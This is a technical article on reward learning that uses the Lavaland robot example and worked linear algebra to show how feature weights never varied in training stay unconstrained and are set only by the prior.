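# Reward Features That Never Vary in Training: Unconstrained Directions of the Reward Posterior

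## Rewards as weighted features, and a robot trained without lava

A reward function assigns a number to what a machine does, and the machine looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Hardly anyone can write out in full the reward they want, so reward learning, a branch of machine learning, infers the function from what people do, prefer or write down. But a person's choice is evidence only about the ways in which the options differed, and a machine trained in one set of environments may later encounter something that none of the options contained.

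*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that the field has used since. Alice, an engineer, wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and Rob drives through it if that is the quickest way to the target.

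Lavaland is a small simulated world based on the story. Rob moves around a grid one cell at a time in the four compass directions, and every cell is target, grass, dirt or lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The maps Rob encounters after training are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Rob's true objective always included avoiding lava, but Alice had no occasion to express it. In the simplest version of Lavaland, Rob has a lava detector, which read zero on every cell of the training map. In harder versions, lava has no detector of its own, but the simplest version is enough to show the problem.

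### Features, weights and paths

The environment in work of this kind is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for Rob, the cells), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also fix a horizon, the number of steps Rob gets. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for each state and time step. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states Rob passes through in one run.

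Features are measured properties of a state, such as whether it is a grass cell. Adding them up along a trajectory gives its feature counts, φ(ξ). A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and sums the results:

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Suppose Alice's weights are +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, and the lava weight is 0 because she never changed it. The training map has two routes to the target, A and B, and a later map adds a third, C.

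| Path | Target | Dirt cells | Grass cells | Lava cells | Reward under Alice's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, round the lawn | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| B, across the lawn | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 |
| C, across the lava | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 − 4 + 0 = 6 |

In training, Rob takes path A, which is what Alice wanted. On the later map, path C scores well above the other two. If Alice's true weight on lava is −50, path C is worth −44 to her.

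The reward difference between two paths is the weighted sum of their feature differences, the counts of one path minus the counts of the other. For A minus B, the differences are 0 for target, +5 for dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the reward difference is 5 × (−1) + (−2) × (−3) = 1. Because both paths have the same target count, A would still beat B by one point if Alice had given the target 100 points instead of ten.

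When actions have uncertain results, the same arithmetic works with averages. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the value of a policy as w · μ, where μ is the policy's expected feature counts, with later steps discounted. Two policies with equal expected feature counts therefore have the same value under any weights. Their motivating example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but would not have trusted themselves to write down the weights.

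Their algorithm avoids this problem by searching for a policy whose feature counts lie within a small distance ε of an expert driver's. If the weights are bounded in size, that policy earns a reward within ε of the expert's, so the algorithm need not find the expert's weights. Matching her counts is therefore enough in the environment where she drove, which explains why ignorance of a weight can go unnoticed for so long. In a new environment, matching them may be impossible or pointless, and then the robot has to work from the weights.

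### Three kinds of evidence, one likelihood

People can give evidence about weights by demonstrating the task, by picking the better of two trajectories, or by writing down a reward function, as Alice did. The function a designer writes down is called a proxy reward because it may differ from the one she intends. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and inferring it from a proxy and the environment the proxy was meant for is called inverse reward design (IRD).

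These look like very different sorts of data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them all as one sort: a person picks an option from a set, and the better an option is by her true reward, the more probable it is that she picks it. For a linear reward the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | w) = exp(β w · φ(c)) / Σ exp(β w · φ(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and φ(c) stands for the feature counts of the behaviour that option c leads to (the expected counts, if it can lead to several). Only two things change from one kind of data to another.

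| Evidence | What the person chooses from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on offer | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory she could have produced | the trajectory itself |
| Proxy reward | every reward function she could have written | what the robot would do with it in the training environment |

The number β describes how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick the best option. With β = 1 and the weights above, Alice chooses path A over path B with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73; with β = 3 it is about 0.95. In the limit of large β, where the chooser is perfectly reliable, she chooses A over B only if w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is at least zero. With the dirt weight fixed at −1, choosing A then implies that the grass weight is −2.5 or lower.

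What a choice reveals about the reward depends on the options available. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person compares a path over the rug with one around it and chooses the path around it. Her choice rules out every reward on which walking over the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal's value, because both paths end there. A demonstration in the same room does give information about the goal's value, since the demonstrator could have gone somewhere else. But the robot doesn't see which options the demonstrator was choosing from, so it has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

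Demonstrations raise two further difficulties. The first is that a demonstrator cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are partly random. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore model a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, each judged by the expected reward from that action onwards. The second is that the denominator sums over all possible behaviours, which Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, observe is hard to compute with when the space is very large and the reward is not linear. Their method counts a demonstration as better than the trajectories the learning agent has produced, which keeps the set of options finite and visible. Neither change alters the basic form, the exponential of the true reward divided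 by a sum of the same exponential over the alternatives, and Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) still start from it in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

Many earlier papers set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether that was safe in gridworlds where the reward was a weighted sum of cell colours. They estimated β from a simulated person's feedback on a few rewards the robot already knew, then compared this estimate with the default. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimate did much better than the default and about as well as the true β. Setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low, because the robot then treats the person's mistakes as considered judgements, so they advise guessing low when in doubt.

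### What a proxy reward is evidence of

The bottom row of the table gives the assumption behind IRD. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better the behaviour a proxy produces in the training environment, judged by the designer's true reward, the more likely she is to write that proxy. This assumes Alice is competent about the maps she had in mind. Her proxy may be wrong on other maps, so the robot should not act as though it were right there.

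Consider the 0 that stands against lava in her weights. Read literally, it means that lava is harmless. Under the IRD assumption Rob has to ask what else Alice could have written, and a reward with −50 against lava, or +50, would have sent him along exactly the same path in training. She had no reason to prefer one number to another, so the number she left there is no evidence of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards which produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever of them the designer wrote. (Strictly, the proxy supports them equally; if one was more plausible beforehand, it still is.)

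The paper also offers an approximation in which a proxy works much like a demonstration. Rob computes the feature counts of what he would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then proceeds as if he had watched β demonstrations with those counts. A more trustworthy designer corresponds to a higher β, which has the same effect as more demonstrations, all from a map without lava.

The assumption is open to at least two objections. First, it requires Rob to know which environment Alice was designing for. The formalism takes this as given, but a real design team may have had several environments in mind, or none very clearly. Second, it treats her mistakes as random noise, which doesn't fit a designer who always underrates the same hazard. The authors list systematic errors among the topics for later work. Neither objection supports the literal reading, though, because that reading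 treats Alice's silence about lava as a considered opinion, which is harder to defend than either of these simplifications.

### From a choice to a belief

The likelihood is the probability of a choice given a set of weights. Rob needs the probability of each set of weights given the observed choice, which he can calculate with Bayes' theorem. He starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of weights before any data. He multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the observed choice under those weights, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The resulting list of probabilities is called the posterior, and a robot's "belief" means only this list.

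Suppose Rob knows every weight except the one on grass, which is either −3 or −2, and gives each value a prior probability of one half. Alice compares the two training paths and picks A. If the grass weight is −3, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and with β = 1 she picks A with probability 0.73. If it is −2, A is still worth 2 but B is worth 3, and she picks A with probability 0.27.

| Grass weight | Prior | Likelihood of choosing A | Product | Posterior |
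|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.365 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.27 |

If Alice independently makes the same choice again, the posterior on −3 rises to 0.88. If Rob had started with a prior of only 0.2 on −3, the first choice would have raised it to 0.40, and further choices of A would soon have raised it above one half. Repeated choices can therefore correct a poor prior on the grass weight when the options differ in grass.

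The same calculation shows the harm in overestimating how reliably Alice chooses. Suppose the true weight is −3 and Alice picks B by mistake. If Rob assumes β = 1, his probability for the true weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, which her next few answers can correct. If he assumes β = 3, it falls to 0.05.

This way of learning rewards goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a distribution over rewards because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. In one of their small examples, an expert keeps steering towards a certain state, and a high reward at that state explains this as well as a high reward at either of two others it can lead to. They also acknowledged that someone has to choose the prior. A uniform prior suits a modeller who claims to know nothing, a bell curve or a sharper peak around zero suits a world where most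 states hardly matter, and a distribution concentrated at both ends suits a task with a few valuable goals. The choice tends to have little effect on weights that the data constrain.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still use this set-up of a prior, a likelihood with β in it, and a posterior, and have extended the method to learning from the raw pixels of Atari games. They keep a whole distribution over rewards because demonstrations are limited in number, and because several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

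Lava belongs to the latter group. Suppose the two possible values are now for lava's weight, 0 and −50, instead of grass's. Neither A nor B crosses any lava, so Alice picks A with the same probability under both values. Any other demonstration she could give on the training map, and any proxy she could write for it, is also equally likely under both. But on the later map, where path C is open, the decision depends entirely on lava's weight, and Rob has to decide what to believe about it without any evidence from training.

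## Finding the weights that the training environments leave unconstrained

With four terrain types and two paths, you can see from the feature counts that Alice's choices provide no information about the weight on lava. Inspecting the counts isn't enough when there are forty features, or when some features vary only together. The general test is a short linear algebra calculation on the feature differences between options. An engineer can run it before anyone has answered any questions, because it uses only the options.

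Differences are enough because the weights enter the likelihood in no other way. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice formula by exp(β w · φ(c)) gives

P(c | w) = 1 / Σ exp(β w · (φ(c′) − φ(c)))

If a direction u in weight space has a zero dot product with every one of these differences, adding any multiple of u to the weights changes no term in the sum, so the choice stays exactly as probable. Larian and colleagues define the feature-difference span of an environment as everything that can be built by scaling and adding the feature differences between its feasible trajectories. The difference span of a training set is built the same way from the differences in all its environments, and the unconstrained directions are the ones at right angles to it.

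The same rule applies to proxy rewards, because each proxy leads to an average over trajectories, and the difference between two such averages is a combination of differences between trajectories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the closely related result that adding the same vector to the features throughout the training environment doesn't change the IRD posterior, since anything added equally to every option cancels.

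### The procedure

1. List the trajectories that the person could have compared. Put two trajectories in the same group only if the data source can set one against the other.
2. In each group, pick one trajectory as a reference and subtract its feature counts from those of every other trajectory in the group.
3. Stack the resulting differences as the rows of a matrix X, with one column per feature.
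4. Compute the rank of X, which is the number of independent rows, and its null space, which is the set of all vectors u with Xu = 0. The null space contains the unconstrained directions. Its dimension is the number of features minus the rank.
5. List the trajectories available in deployment, take their differences in the same way, and multiply them by the vectors of the null space. If any product differs from zero, the robot may have to make a choice there that no training data could have informed.

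The grouping in step 1 depends on the kind of feedback. According to Larian and colleagues, a comparison can pair any two trajectories in an environment, whereas a demonstration or correction compares a trajectory only with others that have the same starting state. An emergency stop pairs a run with the same run halted partway, so the two can differ only in features that the full run would have encountered.

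A large set of comparisons gives X many rows, but finding its null space doesn't require storing them all. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the average of each difference multiplied by its own transpose, a square matrix with one row and one column per feature and the same null space as X. The paper also bounds the error of the estimated weights, but it measures that error with this matrix, which gives an error along an unconstrained direction length zero. The bound therefore holds however wrong the lava weight is.

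### Four features, worked through

Suppose the training map offers paths D, E and F, all from the same starting cell, and that Alice may compare any of them.

| Path | Grass | Dirt | Target | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, along the dirt | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| E, across the lawn | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F, the long way round | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| G, stopping short of the target | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Leave G aside for the moment and take D as the reference. The rows of X are

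E − D = (2, −4, 0, 0)

F − D = (0, 2, 0, 0)

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The remaining pair, F and E, doesn't raise the rank, since F − E is the second row minus the first. With four features and a rank of 2, there are two unconstrained directions, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). One is lava, as expected. The other is the target, which Alice built the robot to reach. Its weight is unconstrained because all three paths end there.

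Path G covers the same dirt as D but never reaches the target, so adding it contributes the row G − D = (0, 0, −1, 0). The rank rises to 3, and only the lava weight remains unconstrained.

G has the same counts as path D without its last step, so a person who can compare pieces of trajectories can supply this row from path D alone. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for rewards that can differ at every step. With unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, only the rewards of steps the environment makes impossible remain free. With comparisons of whole trajectories from the start, more remains free, including the reward of every step that no run can reach.

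Whether the missing weights matter depends on step 5. Suppose a later map offers path H, with counts (0, 7, 1, 0), and path J, which crosses one lava cell, with counts (0, 3, 1, 1). The difference H − J is (0, 4, 0, −1), and its product with the lava direction is −1. If dirt has a weight of −1, J is better for any lava weight above −4 and H is better for any weight below it. The training data are consistent with both. Larian and colleagues' proof of their single-environment theorem includes a method for this step, which subtracts from the deployment difference the part that lies in the difference span. This leaves (0, 0, 0, −1), the only unconstrained direction that affects the choice between H and J. When the null space is large, this method avoids having to search all of it.

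The same test applies to the target weight. If every path on the later map reaches one target, the deployment differences have a zero in the target column, and Rob doesn't need to know the weight. But suppose the only route to the target crosses nine grass cells and four dirt cells, and Rob may instead end the run immediately, with all counts at zero. At −3 for grass and −1 for dirt, the trip loses 31 points, so Rob should go only if the target is worth more than that. Paths D, E and F fit a target weight of 10 as well as one of 100, so they don't determine whether Rob should go.

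An equivalent yes-or-no test is to append the deployment differences to X as new rows and check whether the rank increases. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a condition of this form for demonstrations, using a matrix of transition probabilities and discount factors in place of feature differences. If observing an expert in the new environment would not constrain the reward any further, every reward that fits the training experts yields an optimal policy there. Otherwise, at least one such reward yields a suboptimal policy.

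### Other ways for a weight to escape the data

Absent lava and the ever-present target show up as columns of zeros. The other cases are harder to spot.

| Feature in training | What stays unconstrained | When it matters in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | its weight | some option contains it |
| Always present to the same degree | its weight | options differ in how much of it they contain |
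| Measured by two sensors that always agree | the difference between the sensors' weights | the sensors disagree |
| Cost per step, with all options equally long | a constant added to the reward of every step | options differ in length |
| Fixed within each environment, different between them | its weight | the robot can choose between the two conditions |

Suppose two sensors both count grass cells and always agree in training. Their columns in X vary from row to row, so a search for columns of zeros would miss the problem. Because the columns are identical, the vector with 1 for one sensor and −1 for the other lies in the null space. Even if the data fix the sum of the two weights at −3, they can't distinguish (−3, 0) from (0, −3) or (10, −13). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a version of Lavaland around such a pair of sensors, in which one sensor reads lava as grass and the other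 reads it as the target. Looking at the weights one at a time is misleading here too, because both appear unconstrained when only their difference is.

The per-step cost is the most disputed of these cases. In learning from comparisons, people usually see short segments of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) also assumes equal lengths for its datasets. If every segment covers five cells, the four terrain counts always add up to five, and the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) lies in the null space. Adding 2 to every weight raises grass from −3 to −1 and dirt from −1 to +1. A segment with five dirt cells still beats one with three dirt cells and two grass cells by four points, as before. But the robot now earns a point for each dirt cell, so it can score higher by wandering than by finishing.

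Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when the agent acts forever, because the agent collects the constant whatever it does. When a run can end early, the constant can change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) study the first setting in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the constant a representational unidentifiability, meaning that it only affects how the reward is written down, like counting in cents instead of dollars. They contrast this with experimental unidentifiability, which observations in other environments can remove. Knox and colleagues prove that when trajectories of different lengths are possible from a state, comparisons based on summed reward are not guaranteed to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. In the worked example, paths D and F have seven and nine cells, so (1, 1, 1, 1) is not in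 the null space.

Some unconstrained directions are harmless on every map. If an engineer adds the number of steps as a fifth feature in Lavaland, the null space gains the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), because the number of steps is always the sum of the four terrain counts. No two trajectories on any map can differ along this vector, so step 5 always clears it. Rolland and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that no feature be a combination of the others.

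Many methods add a condition on the weights so that a unique answer exists, and this can easily hide an unconstrained direction by accident. The condition is harmless when each item in a ranking has a single score. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, since only score differences affect the choices, and no future comparison between those items could depend on the sum. Zhu and colleagues impose the same condition on feature weights. In the worked example with path G included, if the data have fixed grass at −3, dirt at −1 and the target at 10, the lava weight must be −6 to bring the sum to zero. The output would list that weight beside the other three without showing that it was set by convention.

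### Rain in one environment, none in the other

Suppose it always rains in the first training environment and never in the second, and a feature records whether the run took place in rain. Every trajectory scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The rain column of X is zero throughout because each row compares trajectories within one environment, even though the pooled training data contain both values. This result depends on how the feature is defined. If it counted rainy steps instead of rainy runs, long and short paths in the first environment would differ in it, and the second environment would show how much of that difference was due to length alone.

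Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts, even in different environments, can identify a reward that may depend freely on a part of the state the agent cannot influence, such as weather or stock market fluctuations. Each expert's options all share the same weather, so her choices don't reveal how much she values it. A policy trained on an unidentified reward can still be optimal in new environments. In a 400-state gridworld where wind pushes the agent about, the researchers observed experts under different distributions of wind. After four experts, a further one added nothing, and the reward was still not identified. The policy trained on the recovered reward was nevertheless optimal under winds that none of the experts had faced, because the agent cannot choose the wind and doesn't need to know how much anyone likes it.

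A robot that can wait for dry weather does need the weight on rain. It can learn that weight only from a comparison across environments, such as whether Alice prefers path D in the rain or in the dry. That pair gives a row with a single 1, in the rain column. Human feedback on language models has the same structure, with prompts in place of environments. People usually rank several answers to one prompt, so any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason. Answers to different prompts differ more on average, so people label them more accurately.

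### Unconstrained and merely bounded

A weight can be uncertain without being unconstrained. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes, and she prefers D to both E and F. Preferring D to F means that the dirt weight is zero or lower. Preferring D to E means that the grass weight is at most twice the dirt weight, so if the dirt weight is −1, the grass weight is −2 or lower, such as −3 or −3,000. This leaves the grass weight very uncertain, but it has an upper bound that another comparison on the same kind of map could move, whereas the lava weight has no upper or lower bound.

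A direction is therefore unconstrained exactly when weights that fit the data still fit after moving any distance along it, forwards or backwards. It is bounded if the data eventually rule out the weights on at least one side. Amin and Singh describe the set of rewards consistent with observed optimal behaviour as a polytope, a region with flat sides, and keep it finite by assuming a minimum and maximum reward. With limits of −100 and 100 in the example, grass ranges from −100 to −2 and lava from −100 to 100. The modeller chose all of these numbers except the −2, which comes from Alice.

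Alice's choices reveal more about the weights if she sometimes makes mistakes. If β is known to be 1 and the grass and dirt weights are −3 and −1, she picks D over E 88% of the time, and D over F 88% of the time. Those two frequencies determine both weights exactly. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in general, choices with this sort of noise reveal how much better one option is, whereas error-free choices reveal only which is better. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. When one option is much better than the other, even a rough estimate of the difference takes a lot of data. If the target is worth 10 points, Alice picks G over D about once in 22,000 times, so in practice her answers establish only that the target is worth a lot.

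Passing the rank test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a safe choice in deployment. Adding G removed the target weight from the unconstrained list, but an error-free preference for D over G shows only that the weight is not negative. Rob still cannot tell whether reaching the target is worth losing 31 points by crossing the lawn. For him to find out, Alice would have to compare options that trade the target against a loss of about 31 points.

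### How the check can mislead

The matrix has columns only for features that someone has listed. Without the lava column, the four paths in the worked example give three features and a rank of 3, so no direction is unconstrained. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that searching over feature weights simplifies the problem but requires knowing the feature functions. In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment decisions, which had 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 to identify the reward up to a constant, but its rank was 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), the corresponding matrix had the full rank of 803 and the reward was identified exactly. This assumption was true by construction in their simulation, but the matrix would also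 have had full rank for a real firm that cared about a fourth feature. The section on learned features discusses how to handle features that nobody listed.

Sampling causes the opposite error, because a few hundred random trajectories may miss part of the difference span, which covers everything the environment allows. In a gridworld with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly sampled pairs of trajectories rarely differed in lava contact. An engineer who built X from too few such pairs could find a column of zeros for lava even though the map contains it. This is an error when the reward is learned from demonstrations, because the demonstrator also chose against every path that the sample missed. It is not an error when X is built from comparisons already collected, since those pairs are all the evidence there is.

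Planning can check for variation along the null space that sampling missed. For each vector u in a basis of the null space, the engineer computes the trajectories with the largest and smallest possible values of u · φ(ξ) from the same starting state. If the two values are equal for every basis vector and every starting state, no two feasible trajectories from the same start differ along these directions, and the null space is correct. If they differ, the new pair gives a missing row, and the engineer adds it and repeats the test on the smaller null space. The number of rows added this way cannot exceed the number of features.

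When outcomes are partly random and an engineer estimates expected feature counts by simulation, small errors turn columns of zeros into columns of small numbers, and the computed rank is too high. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. For their own matrix, they replace the rank test with a requirement that the second smallest eigenvalue exceed an amount proportional to the error in the estimated transition probabilities. With feature differences, an engineer can take the same precaution by computing the singular values of X, which measure how much the rows vary along each direction, and treating any value within the estimation error as zero. A value somewhat above that error belongs to a feature that varies rarely or slightly, a different problem that the section on more data covers.

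Finally, the calculation assumes that people judge a trajectory by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences between segments in a gridworld and found that regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour, predicted them better than summed reward did. In one of their illustrations, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one segment and escapes a crash with a scrape in the other. Neither segment contains a crash, so the crash column of X is zero, but they expect most people to prefer the scrape because the other car is about to crash. Such answers carry information about the crash weight, but a learner that assumes summed reward cannot use it and will attribute the preference to whatever differed between the segments, including the scrape. The two models agree for whole runs from the same start to a terminal state with no randomness in the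 outcomes, so this problem does not affect the comparisons of D, E and F.

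## The shape of the posterior along an unconstrained direction

Rob's posterior also covers the unconstrained directions that the rank test finds. It assigns a probability to every possible lava weight, and software that summarises it prints a mean and variance for lava in the same format as for grass.

To explain the lava row, we can write the weight vector w as the sum of a constrained part v, which lies in the difference span, and an unconstrained part z, which is perpendicular to that span. In the worked example with path G, v contains the grass, dirt and target weights, and z contains the lava weight.

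Adding an unconstrained direction u to the weights raises the reward of every option in a choice by the same amount, k = u · φ(c), which is 0 for lava and 1 for the target on paths D, E and F. As the previous section showed, the choice then stays exactly as probable. The likelihood therefore depends on v alone, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(v, z | data) ∝ P(data | v) p(v) p(z | v)

Summing over z leaves p(v | data) ∝ P(data | v) p(v). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

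p(z | v, data) = p(z | v)

So for any given values of the other weights, training leaves Rob's belief about lava unchanged. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) derives this result for any statistical model in which some combination of parameters has no effect on the data. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives a more abstract version that also covers models with infinitely many parameters.

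The data can still shift the lava weight, but only if the prior links lava to grass, so that learning about grass changes the belief about lava. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. If the prior treats the two parts as independent, the posterior over z is the same as the prior over z.

### The cancellation in inverse reward design

In IRD the option that Alice picks is a proxy w̃, and it stands for Rob's average behaviour under that proxy on the training map. If φ̃ is the expected feature counts of this behaviour, the likelihood in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is

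P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

where Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Each φ̃ is an average over training trajectories. If u · φ(ξ) equals k for all of those trajectories, it equals k for every such average too, and moving from w to w + u multiplies top and bottom by exp(βk).

Computing Z̃ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, and the paper offers two approximations. The maximum-entropy version replaces Z̃ with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

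Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

Here, moving to w + u multiplies the integral by exp(k) and Z by exp(βk), which is again the same factor that multiplies the numerator. This approximation may distort the posterior over the constrained weights, but it adds no false evidence about lava.

Proposition 1 of the paper, the result about shifted features mentioned earlier, rests on the same cancellation. It leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector φ₀ to the feature counts. The shift doesn't change how Rob plans, so φ̃ becomes φ̃ + φ₀ for every proxy, and a factor exp(β w · φ₀) comes out of both the numerator and the integral. One consequence is that a feature which is always present is in the same position as one which is never present. The target count is 1 on each of D, E and F. Subtract 1 throughout and, by Proposition 1, the posterior stays as it was, but the target column now reads zero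 on every path, just as the lava column does. (The shift has to be equal for whole trajectories. A constant added at every step meets this condition when all runs have the same length, as they do under the paper's fixed horizon.)

The second approximation replaces the integral with a sum over randomly drawn weight vectors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate w in the sum as well, and the formula in the paper reads

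Ẑ(w) = w · φ_w + Σ exp(β w · φᵢ)

where φ_w and φᵢ are the counts Rob gets by optimising w and the i-th sampled vector. The first term lacks the exponential that all the others have. For lava this makes no difference, because k is zero and no term changes. For an always-present feature it does.

Suppose the training map has only paths D, E and F, with β = 1, dirt at −1 and grass at −3. Alice's proxy leads to path D. The sum contains two sampled vectors, one leading to D and the other to F. The data cannot constrain the target weight, so the likelihood should be the same in every row.

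| Target weight | Likelihood, formula as printed | Likelihood, first term exponentiated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.63 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Without any evidence, the printed formula assigns a higher probability to a target weight of 10 than to one of 7, and it assigns a negative probability to a weight of 5. The missing exponential is almost certainly a misprint. Implementing the first term as exp(β w · φ_w) restores the property for every unconstrained direction.

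### How the prior sets the mean and variance

When the training data contain no lava, some common priors lead to quite different beliefs about it. A standard normal is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Prior on the weights | What the data settle | Resulting belief about lava |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard normals | all the other weights | mean 0, variance 1 |
| Standard normals, grass and lava correlated at 0.6 | the grass weight is −2 | mean −1.2, variance 0.64 |
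| Uniform on the unit sphere, 3 features | the ratio of the other two | uniform from −1 to 1, variance 1/3 |
| Uniform on the unit sphere, 50 features | the ratios of the other 49 | peaked at 0, variance 1/50 |

With independent normal priors, lava's posterior is the same as its prior, so the width of that prior can settle practical questions. On the later map with paths H and J, the detour H is better if lava is worth less than −4. The probability of this is about 1 in 32,000 under a standard normal prior, 34% if the standard deviation is 10, and 48% if it is 100. All three priors fit Alice's choices equally well. A very wide prior is usually a safe default for grass because the data will soon outweigh it, but the data can't correct the width chosen for lava.

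An engineer might give the weights for grass and lava a positive correlation in the prior because a robot should keep off both. If the two weights are standard normals with correlation ρ, learning that grass has weight g gives lava's weight a mean of ρg and a variance of 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.6 and g = −2, the mean is −1.2 and the variance is 0.64. Rob now puts 95% probability on a weight between −2.77 and 0.37, so he is fairly confident that lava is bad. If the engineer had chosen a correlation of −0.6, the same answers from Alice would have given a mean of +1.2, and Rob would have been equally confident that lava was good.

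Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this general situation as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one, but some quantities have the same distribution after the data as before. In the correlated example, the unchanged quantity is the lava weight minus 0.6 times the grass weight, which has mean 0 and variance 0.64 both before and after training. The distribution of the lava weight itself does change, since its mean moved.

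This matters when detecting an unconstrained weight from the posterior alone. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, represents identifiability by how close the posterior stays to the prior, and the blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) suggests a similar measure. Comparing the prior and posterior for the lava weight alone would show a clear change and suggest that the robot had learned something. A more reliable check is to rerun the inference with a different prior correlation, which leaves the grass weight at about −2 but changes the sign of the lava weight.

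When an unconstrained direction mixes several features, the prior also determines how the total weight is divided among them. Suppose the data fix the sum of the weights at −3 for the two sensors that both count grass in training. If both weights have a prior variance of 1, each has a posterior mean of −1.5. If the second has a prior variance of 4, the posterior means are −0.6 and −2.4. Rob then relies four times as heavily on the second sensor, only because the engineer was less sure about its weight beforehand.

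The unit sphere is a natural choice when the learner assumes error-free choices. Doubling every weight then changes no choice, so the modeller fixes the length of the weight vector at one. The squares of the n weights therefore add up to one, and since the prior treats all the weights alike, each square averages 1/n. This average is the variance of the lava weight ℓ, and learning the ratios of the other weights doesn't change it. The density of ℓ is proportional to (1 − ℓ²)^((n−3)/2), which is flat for three features and sharply peaked for fifty.

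Fifty is a realistic number, and the harder versions of Lavaland have that many feature dimensions. A standard deviation of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 could be mistaken for the result of a careful measurement. The probability that lava's weight exceeds 0.5 in size is one half with three features and roughly 1 in 5,000 with fifty, although the engineer has only added features and learned nothing about lava. Part of this drop is due to scale, since the other weights shrink too. But the prior also makes it very unlikely that one weight dominates the rest. If the running example had 46 more features with weights of zero, rescaling its weight vector to length one would put lava at −0.98, which is practically impossible under the fifty-dimensional prior.

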